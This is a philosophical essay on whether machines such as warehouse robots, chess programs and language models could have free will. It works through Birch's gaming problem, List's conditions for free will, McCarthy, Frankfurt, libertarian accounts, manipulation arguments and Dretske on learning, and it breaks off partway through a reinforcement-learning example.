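A language model can learn the answers to a test from its training text, without anyone programming them in. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He is writing about sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. A system games a set of criteria when it reproduces the signs people look for, because people look for them, without having the capacity those signs are meant to reveal.

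Birch met a version of the gaming problem when he managed the money of a small charity and wanted to avoid fossil fuels. He found funds that used a list of criteria to exclude the companies with the largest reserves, but their biggest holdings still included multinational oil and gas companies, which had learned to satisfy the criteria. Gaming does not require an intention to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London programmed robotic patients to make pained faces when pressed, so that trainee doctors could learn how hard to press. A visitor who didn't know this might be horrified, but the faces would not be evidence of pain.

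With animals, researchers can look for many different signs of sentience, and if enough occur together, sentience may be the best explanation. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch points out that nobody has to worry that a mouse has studied what people find persuasive. A language model may well have everything it needs for persuasion in its training data, so what it says can always be explained by either sentience or imitation. According to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), an older language model could already imitate a person well enough to pass for one.

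A tester could try to keep the answers out of the training text. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner devised a test of machine consciousness with questions about topics such as ghosts, reincarnation and body swaps, and Schneider suggested giving it only to systems with no access to writing on these subjects. But language models get their abilities from more text than anyone can check thoroughly. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes the resulting dilemma. A model that wasn't trained on the relevant language presumably won't understand the questions, while one that was may simply be repeating what people write.

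A test that discounts a model's "yes" should also discount its "no". *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) measured how likely several models were to answer yes to questions about subjective experience. In one set-up, Qwen3-32b gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 for questions about humans and 0.12 for questions about itself. In a self-referential variant, the figures were 0.68 and 0.31. The researchers also trained a classifier on the model's internal activity, and it gave similarly low figures for the model itself. This is some evidence that the model isn't hiding a belief that it is sentient. But training can teach a model to deny feelings as well as to claim them.

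Discounting what language models say about themselves is consistent with the rule about equal standards. For every candidate, the examiner should ask how much more likely the behaviour is if the candidate has the capacity than if it lacks it. When the lost traveller says that she changed her mind, she is probably reporting something that happened. But the audience learns nothing about an actress's decisions when she says the same line on stage, because the script explains it. The examiner should similarly discount a language model's words wherever its training text could explain them.

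Birch's solution for sentience is to look beneath behaviour for computations that leading theories connect with consciousness, though he says it is not yet clear how to find them in a language model. The examiner can learn more from behaviour when testing for agency and control. A robot's convincing wince leaves open whether it feels pain. But if a system changes its route whenever a new obstacle makes the old one useless, and does so in many situations its training could not have covered, it is hard to say what merely imitating a response to obstacles would mean. A sentence such as "I weighed both routes" is far easier to copy. The examiner should therefore give more weight to what a candidate does when the situation changes than to how it describes its choices.

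### If biology matters, or if nobody is free

These rules keep origin and living tissue out of the wording of the test, but both may still matter to freedom. Someone can argue that machines lack a necessary capacity because of how they came about or what they are made of. Aaronson, for example, suggests that it may be physically impossible to copy a living brain exactly, whereas anyone can copy an ordinary program and run it again. His argument has the right form because this claim could turn out to be false, and the same reasoning would apply to a machine that nobody could copy. Birch and Kristin Andrews take a similar approach to sentience in an article carried by YFile (2023). They say that a change from carbon to silicon would not by itself justify denying the need for precautions. They distrust the signs of feeling in language models because these systems work very differently from brains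 and learn from human text.

A free-will sceptic may object that the rules require a competent adult to pass, because she thinks no adult has free will. The rules do assume that competent adults are free, and passing the test cannot prove it. But she can still use the test to ask whether, if people are free, a given system is free too. The answer is still no for the thermostat, but it may be yes for some other machine.

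A libertarian may need the conditional as well. If he thinks the adult is free only because her choices are undetermined, nothing in her behaviour can confirm it, as Hadley argues.

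## What the main accounts of free will require of a machine

Philosophers disagree about which capacity free will is. Some accounts require an agent to have options and control, while others require it to respond to reasons or to act on desires it approves of. Libertarians add that nothing earlier may have determined the choice. A machine could satisfy one account and fail another, so anyone testing a machine for free will has to know what each account requires.

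### List's three conditions

List bases his three conditions of agency, alternatives and control on Dennett's work, although Dennett did not always require alternatives. Martin Luther reportedly said he could do no other when told to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church. Dennett thought Luther's stand was free anyway, because Luther was its author. List thinks Luther did have an alternative, because he could have abandoned his values and recanted, though he was not prepared to.

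An agent in List's sense acts on beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how things should be or rank possible outcomes. The warehouse robot's map might therefore count as a set of beliefs. Critics object that a language model has no beliefs, since it may give different users contradictory answers and may only be reproducing statistical patterns in text. List replies, using an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann, that an accurate picture of the world helps in predicting text, so training a model to predict text may produce such a picture. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably track places and times. This is some evidence of belief-like states, but it doesn't show that a model has desires.

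List argues that anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs and desires already assumes that the agent has alternatives, because preferences can explain a choice only if there were options to choose from. A political scientist who explains why a woman voted for a party supposes that she could have voted for several, that she compared them against what she wanted, and that she picked one on that basis.

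Control requires that an intentional state, such as a belief, desire or intention, makes the difference to the action. List says two conditionals must be true.

1. If the agent had not had that state, it would not have performed the action.
2. If the agent had had that state in other, similar circumstances, it would still have performed the action.

His example is a committee member who raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. Without the intention his arm would have stayed down, and with it he would have raised his arm even if he had sat in a different chair. The exact pattern of firing in his neurons doesn't make this difference, because a slightly different pattern would have carried the same intention and raised the same arm.

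Suppose the warehouse robot turns left because its map marks the right-hand aisle as blocked. The map makes the kind of difference List requires if the robot would have turned right with a clear map, and would have avoided the marked aisle from other starting points too. If a jammed wheel pulls the robot left whatever the map contains, the map makes no such difference. An experimenter could check both conditionals by editing the map.

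The candidate for free will is the whole system that makes the choices. List attributes free will to a person rather than to her brain, and similarly he would not attribute it to a laptop just because it runs an AI program. For a language-model agent, the candidate is presumably the model together with its harness.

### How a deterministic system can have open options

The demand for alternatives is the hardest of List's conditions to reconcile with determinism. List (2012) argues in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* that the two are compatible if we distinguish what is possible for an agent from what is possible for a physical system.

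Suppose the traveller stands in front of two exits. She wants to reach the street and does not know which exit leads there. Many arrangements of the particles in her body and the station fit this description. Take two of them, A and B, and add an arrangement C in which she is asleep on a bench. If physics is deterministic, each arrangement has exactly one successor:

- A leads to D, in which she walks through the left exit.
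- B leads to E, in which she walks through the right exit.
- C leads to F, in which she is still asleep.

None of these physical paths forks, but a psychological description of the same events does contain a fork. In that description, A and B are a single state, "awake and undecided", because nothing in her beliefs, desires or visible surroundings distinguishes them. Two paths lead on from that state, one to each exit, while only one leads on from sleep.

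List makes this precise by treating a history h as a function that gives the state h(t) of the world at each time t. Determinism means that if two possible histories are the same up to some time, they are the same for ever. A function σ takes each physical state to the agent-level state it realises, and several physical states may realise the same one. In the example, σ(A) = σ(B) but σ(D) ≠ σ(E), so the two agent-level histories match until the traveller chooses and then separate, although the physical histories never matched. List defines an action as possible for an agent if it occurs in some agent-level history that matches her own up to now. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose circuits fix its next move while its goals and its map leave several moves open.

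Many people object that the fork between possible futures reflects only our ignorance of the details. Jesús Zamora makes this objection in a comment on List's blog post *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. He argues that a weather report covering every square metre of the Earth might not settle whether it will rain tomorrow, but this would show only that the report is incomplete, not that the atmosphere has several possible futures. List replies that whether a description forks depends only on the states at its own level, and that our best theories of human behaviour need the level of agents. He also agrees that a fork is not enough for free will. The weather would fail his other conditions because it has no goals and controls nothing.

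List concedes that a deterministic psychology would refute free will as he understands it. If a complete description of someone's beliefs, desires and surroundings always fixed her next action, she would have no alternatives even at the level of agents. This concession is hard to reconcile with his example of ordering soft drinks, since his dislike of alcohol seems to determine his choice every time. He replies that an agent could choose other options even if she will not, often for good reasons. But this reply is harder to defend for a machine whose goals and map always yield the same route, because it is hard to say what makes the other routes ones it could choose.

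Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that more than one future can be open at a higher level when only one is open at the physical level, but denies that this answers the incompatibilist. Decision theorists need options to explain what people do given their goals, not when they deserve blame, so those options may not be the kind that blame requires. Wright also argues that physical facts limit what we ordinarily say a person can do. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue that, on List's own assumptions, physical determinism rules out doing otherwise.

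Wright's point about blame is good, but it counts equally against the traveller and a robot with the same kind of agent-level fork.

### Chess computers and the problem of the observer

List recommends attributing free will to a system only where viewing it as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives do. He denies free will to a chess computer on these grounds. The computer goes through the legal moves and plays the one that its objective function scores highest, which sounds like choosing among options, but he says we could just as well describe it as a rule that takes each position on the board to the next one, with no mention of choice. He treats the thermostat the same way.

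This reply works better for the thermostat, whose rule is short, than for the chess computer, whose rule nobody could write out position by position. In practice, we would say that the computer plays whatever maximises its objective function, and List himself notes that someone might say this description hasn't really eliminated the choice.

It is also unclear whose explanations should count. The computer scientist John McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who work out a chess program's next move from its electronics. A human player may be able to say only that the program will avoid certain disastrous moves (McCarthy 2000). The Martians wouldn't need to mention goals to explain the program, and they might not need to for people either. List would reply, as he does to Dennett, that needing to treat a system as an agent is only evidence of a capacity the system has anyway.

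Maier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, asks whether it is true that a machine chooses, not just whether the description is useful. We can usefully describe marionettes and drones as choosing, although they aren't really agents. But his own case for AI rests on appearances. A strong game-playing program seems to consider several moves and select one, as a person does, and he finds no good argument that this appearance is misleading. List's two conditionals about control provide firmer evidence. Whether the robot would have turned right with a different map doesn't depend on who is explaining the turn, so the Martians would get the same result as everyone else.

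*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects instead that List has described only functional autonomy, the flexible pursuit of fixed ends without a human in control at every moment. It argues that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values, which in turn requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride. It treats moral responsibility as a further level that also requires sensitivity to norms. The paper raises the concern that a developer who accepts List's account will blame the system for harm that the developer caused.

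That fear is reasonable, but it doesn't show that List has misdescribed free will. An employer may have to answer for what an employee freely does, and List says that free will is not sufficient for responsibility. The critique also claims that he treats agent-level descriptions as convenient summaries of things that have no effects of their own. This is a misreading, since his condition of control requires intentional states to make a difference to what happens.

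The demand for revisable goals is more interesting, because a robot might find hundreds of ways to deliver more shelves without being able to consider whether deliveries matter. But the condition is hard to check in people. A mother who has always wanted her children to be safe may never reconsider that goal, and it would be odd to call her less free for that.

Sven Nyholm objects that machines act only when people set them going, so their agency belongs to a collaboration that people start, supervise and manage. List compares a machine waiting for instructions to a hibernating animal. The machine may have free will while it makes choices, even if it makes none between tasks.

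### McCarthy's test of comparing consequences

McCarthy's own account is much simpler than List's. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two parts. The agent works out which actions it could take and what each would lead to, and then it does the one whose result it prefers. For two actions a₁ and a₂ in a situation s, the rule is:

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

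In McCarthy's example, greedy John prefers being richer. One action would leave him with two million dollars and the other with one million, so he takes the first. The process is deterministic, but it has to represent both outcomes, including the one that never happens.

The rule separates two robots that might behave alike in a blocked aisle. One follows an instruction to wait thirty seconds and then try the next aisle. McCarthy would say it has no free will, because it reacts directly to the situation. The other estimates how long each available route would take and picks the fastest, so it satisfies the rule.

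McCarthy also explains what it means for a deterministic system to be able to do something it won't do. We imagine disconnecting one part's outputs from the rest of the system and ask what different outputs could have brought about. The answer depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over it. If we cut at the nerves leading to his muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle he has never learned to ride. The test counts him as unable to dial a secret telephone number he doesn't know only if we cut further in, at an imagined organ that makes his decisions. Used alone, this test would be far too generous, because a thermostat "can" send the opposite signal too, so it also matters that the agent considers its alternatives.

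By this standard most animals have no free will. McCarthy says that a frog flicking its tongue at a fly isn't comparing a future in which it catches the fly with one in which it doesn't. He thought that even apes almost never compare consequences, although Dennett had told him of experiments suggesting that they sometimes do. He proposed an experiment in which an ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf, and six baffles then deflect the prize towards the ape or towards a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 combinations. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it can predict where the prize will bounce.

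Behaviour alone doesn't always show whether a machine has free will in McCarthy's sense. A noughts-and-crosses program that looks ahead has it, and one that looks up each position in a stored table doesn't, though the two can make exactly the same moves. But lookup tables quickly become impractical as they grow. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) argues that a table for any complex environment would need an entry for every possible variation in it. The paper cites a proof by Richens and colleagues that any system able to pursue distant goals in a complex environment must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of it. Success across a wide range of long tasks is therefore evidence about how a system works internally.

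Adlam and colleagues' definition of agency adds probabilities to McCarthy's comparison. An agent models its environment, estimates what each action would lead to, and can reliably take the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose someone is deciding whether to walk to campus, and exercise is worth 5 to her while getting wet is worth −10. Walking is then worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. With an 80% chance of rain, its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so she should take the bus if that is worth more than −3.

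McCarthy's account seems too generous to chess programs and too strict with practised people. Pilots train so that they won't have to compare options when an engine fails, and on this view a pilot who reacts at once exercises no free will. McCarthy accepts this, and says the purpose of practice is often to replace comparison with automatic reaction. As for chess programs, he thinks free will comes in degrees. A car has none, a chess program has a little, and a person has a great deal. One difference is that a human player can think about her whole set of options and notice that her position is cramped, whereas an ordinary program just scores one move after another. He deliberately left praise and blame out of the theory. His account describes something that free choices often involve, but most dogs would fail if it were the whole test.

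### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask how an agent's behaviour would change if its reasons changed. Delarivière's *Artificial Free Will* illustrates their view with Matilda, who is offered money to stop dancing. She may turn down €100, because she doesn't have to act on every good reason, but her responses should form a sensible pattern. If she would stop for exactly €92.35 and no other sum, or if her price kept changing arbitrarily, we would doubt that she was treating the money as a reason.

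Fischer and Ravizza distinguish receptivity, which is recognising reasons, from reactivity, which is acting on them. They require regular receptivity to a range of reasons, in a pattern that an observer can understand. They require only weak reactivity, meaning that at least one good reason to do otherwise would lead the agent to do so. This lower requirement allows for weakness of will, as when a smoker knows exactly why she should refuse a cigarette and takes it anyway. If freedom required acting on every good reason, nobody could freely do what they knew to be wrong.

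A single ignored warning would therefore prove little about the warehouse robot. An examiner would look for a pattern over many cases. A robot that gives way to an empty trolley should also give way to a person lying in the aisle, and it should not change course because somebody has repainted the shelves.

The requirement of weak reactivity may be too easy to meet. The man who cannot stop washing his hands may know that his skin is bleeding, and he would probably stop if the building caught fire. That makes him receptive and weakly reactive, but his washing still doesn't look free. A defender can reply that the fire would trigger a different mechanism, so his behaviour in a fire isn't evidence about the mechanism behind the washing. The reply works only if there is a principled way to tell mechanisms apart. That is difficult in a person but may sometimes be easier in a robot, where an engineer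 can check which part of the software produced the action.

Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own. This is meant to exclude people whose behaviour comes from an implanted device, since manipulation arguments against compatibilism rely on such cases. They think a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which includes seeing herself as the source of her actions and as a fair target for praise and blame. It is hard to say what taking responsibility would be for a warehouse robot. A language model can write "that was my fault", but the gaming problem makes those words weak evidence that it has taken responsibility.

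Delarivière suggests a more gradual process. Agents evaluate what they have done and revise what doesn't fit their intentions, and over time the actions that remain become more fully theirs. An examiner could look for such revision in a machine. But Delarivière is stricter in requiring explicit reasons and the capacity to form beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. A bird that catches prey for reasons of survival does not meet that standard. By contrast, the philosopher Kendy Hess, whom List cites, argues that corporations act from reasons-responsive mechanisms of their own, and so act freely. If she is right, an agent doesn't need a brain of its own to satisfy this account.

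### Endorsing one's own desires

On Harry Frankfurt's account, as *Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarises it, a person acts freely when she acts on a desire that she wants to move her. An addict who takes a drug while wishing that her desire to stop would win acts on a desire she rejects. Luther, by contrast, fully endorsed the convictions he acted on.

Frankfurt also argued that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. Suppose a device in a voter's brain would make him vote for the incumbent if he showed any sign of doing otherwise. He votes for the incumbent for his own reasons, and the device never intervenes. He could not have voted differently, yet he seems just as responsible as any other voter. If Frankfurt is right, a machine could act freely even if it could never have acted differently.

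Endorsement is hard to define for a machine. Engineers could give the robot a procedure that switches off its goal of speed whenever people are nearby. That resembles a desire about a desire, but it may just be another goal with a higher priority, and Frankfurt requires the agent to identify with the desire it acts on. Maier doubts that it makes sense to apply a hierarchy of desires to AI at all. He thinks whether an AI is free shouldn't depend on fine details of how closely its psychology resembles ours.

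The account also faces a regress. If a desire needs the approval of a higher desire, the higher one seems to need approval too. Delarivière describes a similar regress about control, in which someone addicted to pizza tries to control her eating, then finds that her interest in controlling it has become unhealthy and needs controlling too. Frankfurt answered that the series can stop when a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly, without inner conflict. This is plausible for Luther, who had something to struggle with. But engineers can easily build a robot with two levels of goals that don't conflict, and the lack of conflict would then show only that the engineers hadn't built any in.

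### Libertarian accounts and random machines

Libertarians think that a free choice must be open even given every physical detail, so List's agent-level fork would not satisfy them. Robert Kane holds that people are ultimately responsible for their actions only if some of the choices that formed their characters were undetermined. He calls these choices self-forming actions. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault and is torn between stopping to help and going on for the sake of her career.

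Helen Steward thinks determinism threatens agency itself, as well as free will. In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) illustrates her view with his own choice of coffee over tea at breakfast. An agent settles matters that were open until then, but in a deterministic world his choice would have been settled long before he was born. Steward thinks some animals also have this power. As Maier describes her view, a dolphin that can take several routes to the same place settles which one it takes, whereas a rolling rock settles nothing because outside forces fix its path. Her account includes animals far more readily than McCarthy's does, even though hers also requires indeterminism.

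A device that measured quantum events might make a machine's choices undetermined, but, like Turing's roulette wheel, it would not give the machine control over them. People face the same difficulty, which Mele calls the luck problem. If a random event in List's brain had led him to choose coffee, that event would have settled what he had for breakfast, and it is hard to see how List himself would have settled it.

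Kane replies that the businesswoman is trying to do both things and has her own reasons for each. Whichever effort succeeds, she does something she was trying to do, even though nothing determined which effort would succeed. An engineer could copy this structure. Suppose the robot has one process working to deliver an urgent shelf and another working to keep the aisle clear for a nurse with a trolley, and quantum noise affects which process succeeds. Either way, the robot acts on one of its goals. If Kane's reply solves the luck problem for the businesswoman, luck is no more of a problem for this robot.

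A libertarian could still object that the robot isn't really trying to do anything, or that its goals belong to its engineers. Both objections are serious, but neither is about randomness. It also matters to Steward what settles which way the robot goes. If the quantum device settles it, the robot has not, and a better source of random numbers would not change that.

### Whether free will requires consciousness

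None of List's conditions mentions experience, and he argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. An observer can in principle establish from outside whether a system has goals, options and control, whereas consciousness concerns what it is like to be the system. List imagines a philosophical zombie, which would meet all three conditions because it functions exactly as a person does, though it experiences nothing. He also imagines a passive machine that has experiences but meets none of the conditions because it never does anything. Maier's example of consciousness without freedom is a person who still sees yellow and feels pain while an outside controller directs their every movement and thought.

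The zombie case is less persuasive than it looks. Dennett denied that the idea is coherent, and someone who thinks intentions require experience will say the zombie has no intentions and so isn't an agent. List accepts that this would follow if agency itself required consciousness, but he prefers to define free will without assuming that it does, so that the question stays open. *Only what exists can cause*, by contrast, belongs to a line of research that ties free will to consciousness.

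A stronger case for requiring consciousness comes from moral responsibility. The philosopher Peter Strawson put attitudes such as resentment at the centre of holding people responsible. Madva (2019) suggests that, on a view like Strawson's, a responsible agent must be capable of such attitudes, and that they consist partly of felt emotion. He therefore thinks Levy begs the question in arguing that responsibility doesn't require experience. If Madva is right, a machine that feels nothing cannot be responsible. Whether it can have free will depends on whether we define free will as the control that responsibility requires. List doesn't, so he could accept Madva's conclusion and still say that an unfeeling machine might choose freely.

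Surveys show that many people connect freedom with consciousness. *When Would a Robot Have Free Will?* (Nahmias, 2019) describes a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd in which participants read about humanoid robots that behaved like people. Participants judged the robots freer and more responsible when told that the robots were conscious than when told that they were not. The Sharif critique reports that people call robots free only if they presume the robots are conscious, but a difference in degree doesn't support that claim.

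In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2019) then tried to find out what kind of consciousness matters when people attribute free will. They wrote scenarios about future humanoid robots or aliens, and varied whether these had conscious sensations, conscious emotions, and language and intelligence. They tentatively conclude that people give more weight to the capacity for emotion than to conscious sensations or even the capacity to reason. Astobiza (2024), whom List cites, studied whether the public believes that existing AI systems have free will, and List reads the results as broadly negative.

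One difficulty with such surveys is that "conscious" can also mean "deliberate; intentional", a dictionary definition that Sytsma and Snater quote in the supplement to *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*. Someone who reads that a robot isn't conscious may therefore take this to mean that it does nothing on purpose, which would be a good reason to deny it free will on List's account too.

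Surveys bear on List's claim that his conditions capture the commonsense idea of free will, although they cannot show whether freedom requires feeling, since most people could be wrong about that. If people still deny that a robot is free after reading that it has goals, options and control but no emotions, then List's conditions leave out something people care about, and he would have to argue that they are mistaken to think it matters to freedom.

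## Whether being programmed rules out freedom

The warehouse robot might compare routes, respond to reasons and drop a plan that isn't working, but an objector could still say that none of this is its own doing, because engineers made it that way. People's behaviour is also shaped by things they didn't choose, such as their genes, their first language and the parents who teach them to share. An argument from origin is therefore a reason to treat machines differently only if it doesn't also make an ordinary, well-brought-up adult unfree.

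### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A century later Douglas Hartree made a similar point about electronic calculators and automatic pilots. He thought the designer and the operator did all the thinking beforehand. Neither mentioned free will, but Proudfoot argues that they were discussing it, since their complaint is that the machine isn't the real source of what it does.

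Turing's quickest reply was that machines often surprised him, though he admitted that this was largely because he did his own calculations in a hurry. This reply is weak because even a pocket calculator will surprise almost anyone who uses it to multiply two nine-digit numbers. Turing expected his critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in the observer's mind and that the machine deserved no credit for it.

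Turing had a better reply in 1951. A machine without faults does what its program requires, but the people who wrote the program may not know what that will lead to. If it leads to something interesting that nobody anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. He had been thinking about machines that learn since at least 1947, when he imagined one whose instructions had changed beyond recognition while it went on doing useful calculations. He compared it to a pupil who learns a lot from his master and then adds much more by his own work. He saw no reason to credit the programmer with the machine's discoveries, since a teacher doesn't get credit for a pupil's.

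Trained machines fit this description fairly well, because nobody chose their responses one by one. If the warehouse robot learns to nudge empty pallets out of its way, a defender of Lovelace could answer that the nudge was implicit in the training, since the same starting settings and practice would produce it again. That may be true, but if determinism is true, the traveller's habit of asking guards for directions was implicit in her genes and upbringing in the same way. So if the complaint is only that the machine's behaviour follows from what others put in, it may well apply to people too.

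Proudfoot thinks Turing's view was more radical than this. Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", meaning that whether something counts as intelligent depends partly on the observer's state of mind and training. Proudfoot extends this idea to free will, which she compares to colour. An object is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, even though none of its particles is red. Similarly, a machine would have free will if it appeared to normal observers in normal conditions to have free will. For a learning machine, the normal observer would be a teacher who doesn't know how it works inside.

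This is more than a matter of opinion, since an unusual observer can be wrong. But it is hard to see why a normal observer should have to be ignorant of how the robot works. An engineer who studied the robot's network for a year might stop finding the robot surprising, although its control over its movements would not have changed.

### Manipulated people

Much of the philosophical work on whether origins matter concerns people whom somebody else has designed or tampered with. Derk Pereboom, the sceptic who defined basic desert, describes four versions of Professor Plum, who kills a woman called White for his own advantage. In every version, Plum's decision is determined and he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. He acts in character, approves of the desire he acts on, and would have done something else if his reasons had been different enough.

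1. Neuroscientists can change Plum's brain states by radio. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know he will then decide to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly, which leads to the same decision.
3. There are no neuroscientists. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
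4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and earlier events and the laws of nature led him to reason this way.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next, so the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in all four cases. If he is right, the compatibilists' conditions aren't enough for responsibility, because Plum met them in every case.

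Alfred Mele's zygote argument uses one strange case. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. From the present state of the universe and its laws, she works out exactly how to assemble a zygote that will lead to the event, and places it in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who has unusually good self-control. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks the matter over, judges a certain action best and performs it, which brings about the event Diana wanted. The argument then goes as follows.

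1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely.
2. As far as freedom is concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came about and the way any zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely.

A programmed robot is a lot like Ernie, but arguments from cases like his work only if being designed and being determined in the ordinary way are alike in everything that matters. Anyone who uses these arguments against the robot must therefore also deny that any determined person is free. A libertarian can accept that and say people are free because their choices are undetermined. On that view, the robot isn't free because its choices are determined, and having a programmer makes no difference.

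A compatibilist has to reject some step in these arguments. Michael McKenna accepts that there is no relevant difference between Plum's cases but denies that the manipulated Plum is clearly unfree, which philosophers call the hard-line reply. He starts with the ordinary Plum, who doesn't obviously lack responsibility unless we already assume incompatibilism. If nothing relevant differs between the cases, it isn't obvious that the manipulated Plum lacks responsibility either. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, grants that the opposite judgement is attractive. His reply has a serious drawback, since he has to allow that a man may deserve blame for a murder even though scientists made his thinking more selfish moments earlier. But someone who accepts this can't call a robot unfree just because engineers shaped its character.

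Defenders of soft-line replies look for a relevant difference instead. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, argues that McKenna's reply leaves many plausible readings of the four cases unanswered, and that Pereboom's argument fails anyway. For the argument to work, Plum must be both an agent and innocent in the button case. If the neuroscientists produce each of his thoughts as he goes along, he may not be acting at all, in which case we can't infer anything from his innocence about people who do act. If they intervene only briefly and he reasons for himself afterwards, he is clearly an agent, but it is less clear that he is innocent. Pereboom later revised the case to ensure that Plum remained an agent, and philosophers still disagree about whether this weakened the argument.

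In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that when someone else's activity is part of the causal process that leads to Plum's behaviour, it becomes a different kind of process and no longer counts as an exercise of Plum's own agency.

Machines differ in the same way. A drone that a pilot steers by radio is like Plum under continuous control. A warehouse robot that engineers trained last year and then left to work is more like the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at birth, or the one whose community trained him. So the soft-line reply gives a good reason to deny that the remote-controlled drone acts freely, but that reason doesn't apply to every machine with a programmer.

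Ernie's case is harder for a soft-liner, because Diana never interferes after creating the zygote. She did make him to bring about one particular action, but it is hard to see how her purpose reduces his control. If lightning had struck Mary and happened to assemble the same zygote, Ernie would have had the same childhood, brain and reasons. Even if the designer's purpose did matter, it would count against Ernie's freedom more than against that of most trained robots, since Diana foresaw his exact action and engineers rarely foresee exactly what a robot will do. Engineers can, however, inspect the robot's behaviour and retrain it until they like the result, while parents who try something similar with their children usually have less success.

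### Learning and design

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that something an agent does is its own action only if the meaning of its internal states helps to explain it. It isn't enough for those states to have meaning and to cause the behaviour. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, and the word she is singing has a meaning, but the glass would have shattered whatever the word meant.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. At first that state has no particular connection with pecking. The bird pecks at various things, the red pellets taste good, and a connection forms. It forms because the state correlates with the presence of red pellets. This correlation makes the state a sign of red pellets, and it also helps explain why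 the bird now pecks. Dretske would say that the bird pecks because it thinks there is a red pellet in front of it.

A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with the room being cold and switches on the heating, but an engineer connected that state to the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer, must have some internal state that tracks the season, but evolution connected that state to the colour change. Dretske denied that either one acts, because neither learned anything.

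Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should be able to do this when evolution and design can't. Evolution also works by trial and error, over many generations instead of one lifetime. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which makes sense for a cuckoo although it has had no time to learn it. Dretske accepted that his view left no room for innate beliefs and was willing to give them up. On his account, a baby's first attempt to suck isn't an action, though nearly everything an adult does could be. Genes and upbringing therefore don't rule out agency for people, provided that enough learning comes between them and what people do.

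The same should be true of machines. Dretske once wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in neural networks elsewhere. Dretske also told Dennett that people could in principle build something that later acquired meaning of its own, but not something that had it from the moment of creation. That moment is hard to identify in modern networks, because engineers build much of the system by making it learn.

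Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy for a machine to satisfy. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In supervised training, the system labels a picture, receives the correct label and adjusts its settings to make that label more likely next time. A pattern of activity comes to produce the answer "panda" because that pattern tends to occur when the picture shows a panda. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

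Butlin thinks the missing element is a concern with consequences, which reinforcement learning supplies. A system trained this way receives rewards instead of correct answers, and what it does affects the situations it meets next. His main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. A simplified warehouse robot shows how its learning method works. Suppose a crate blocks the only aisle to the packing station. Pushing the crate aside earns nothing, but driving on and delivering the shelf earns 10 points. For each action a in each situation s, the robot keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow. After each action, it corrects its estimate by a fraction of this error:

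R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

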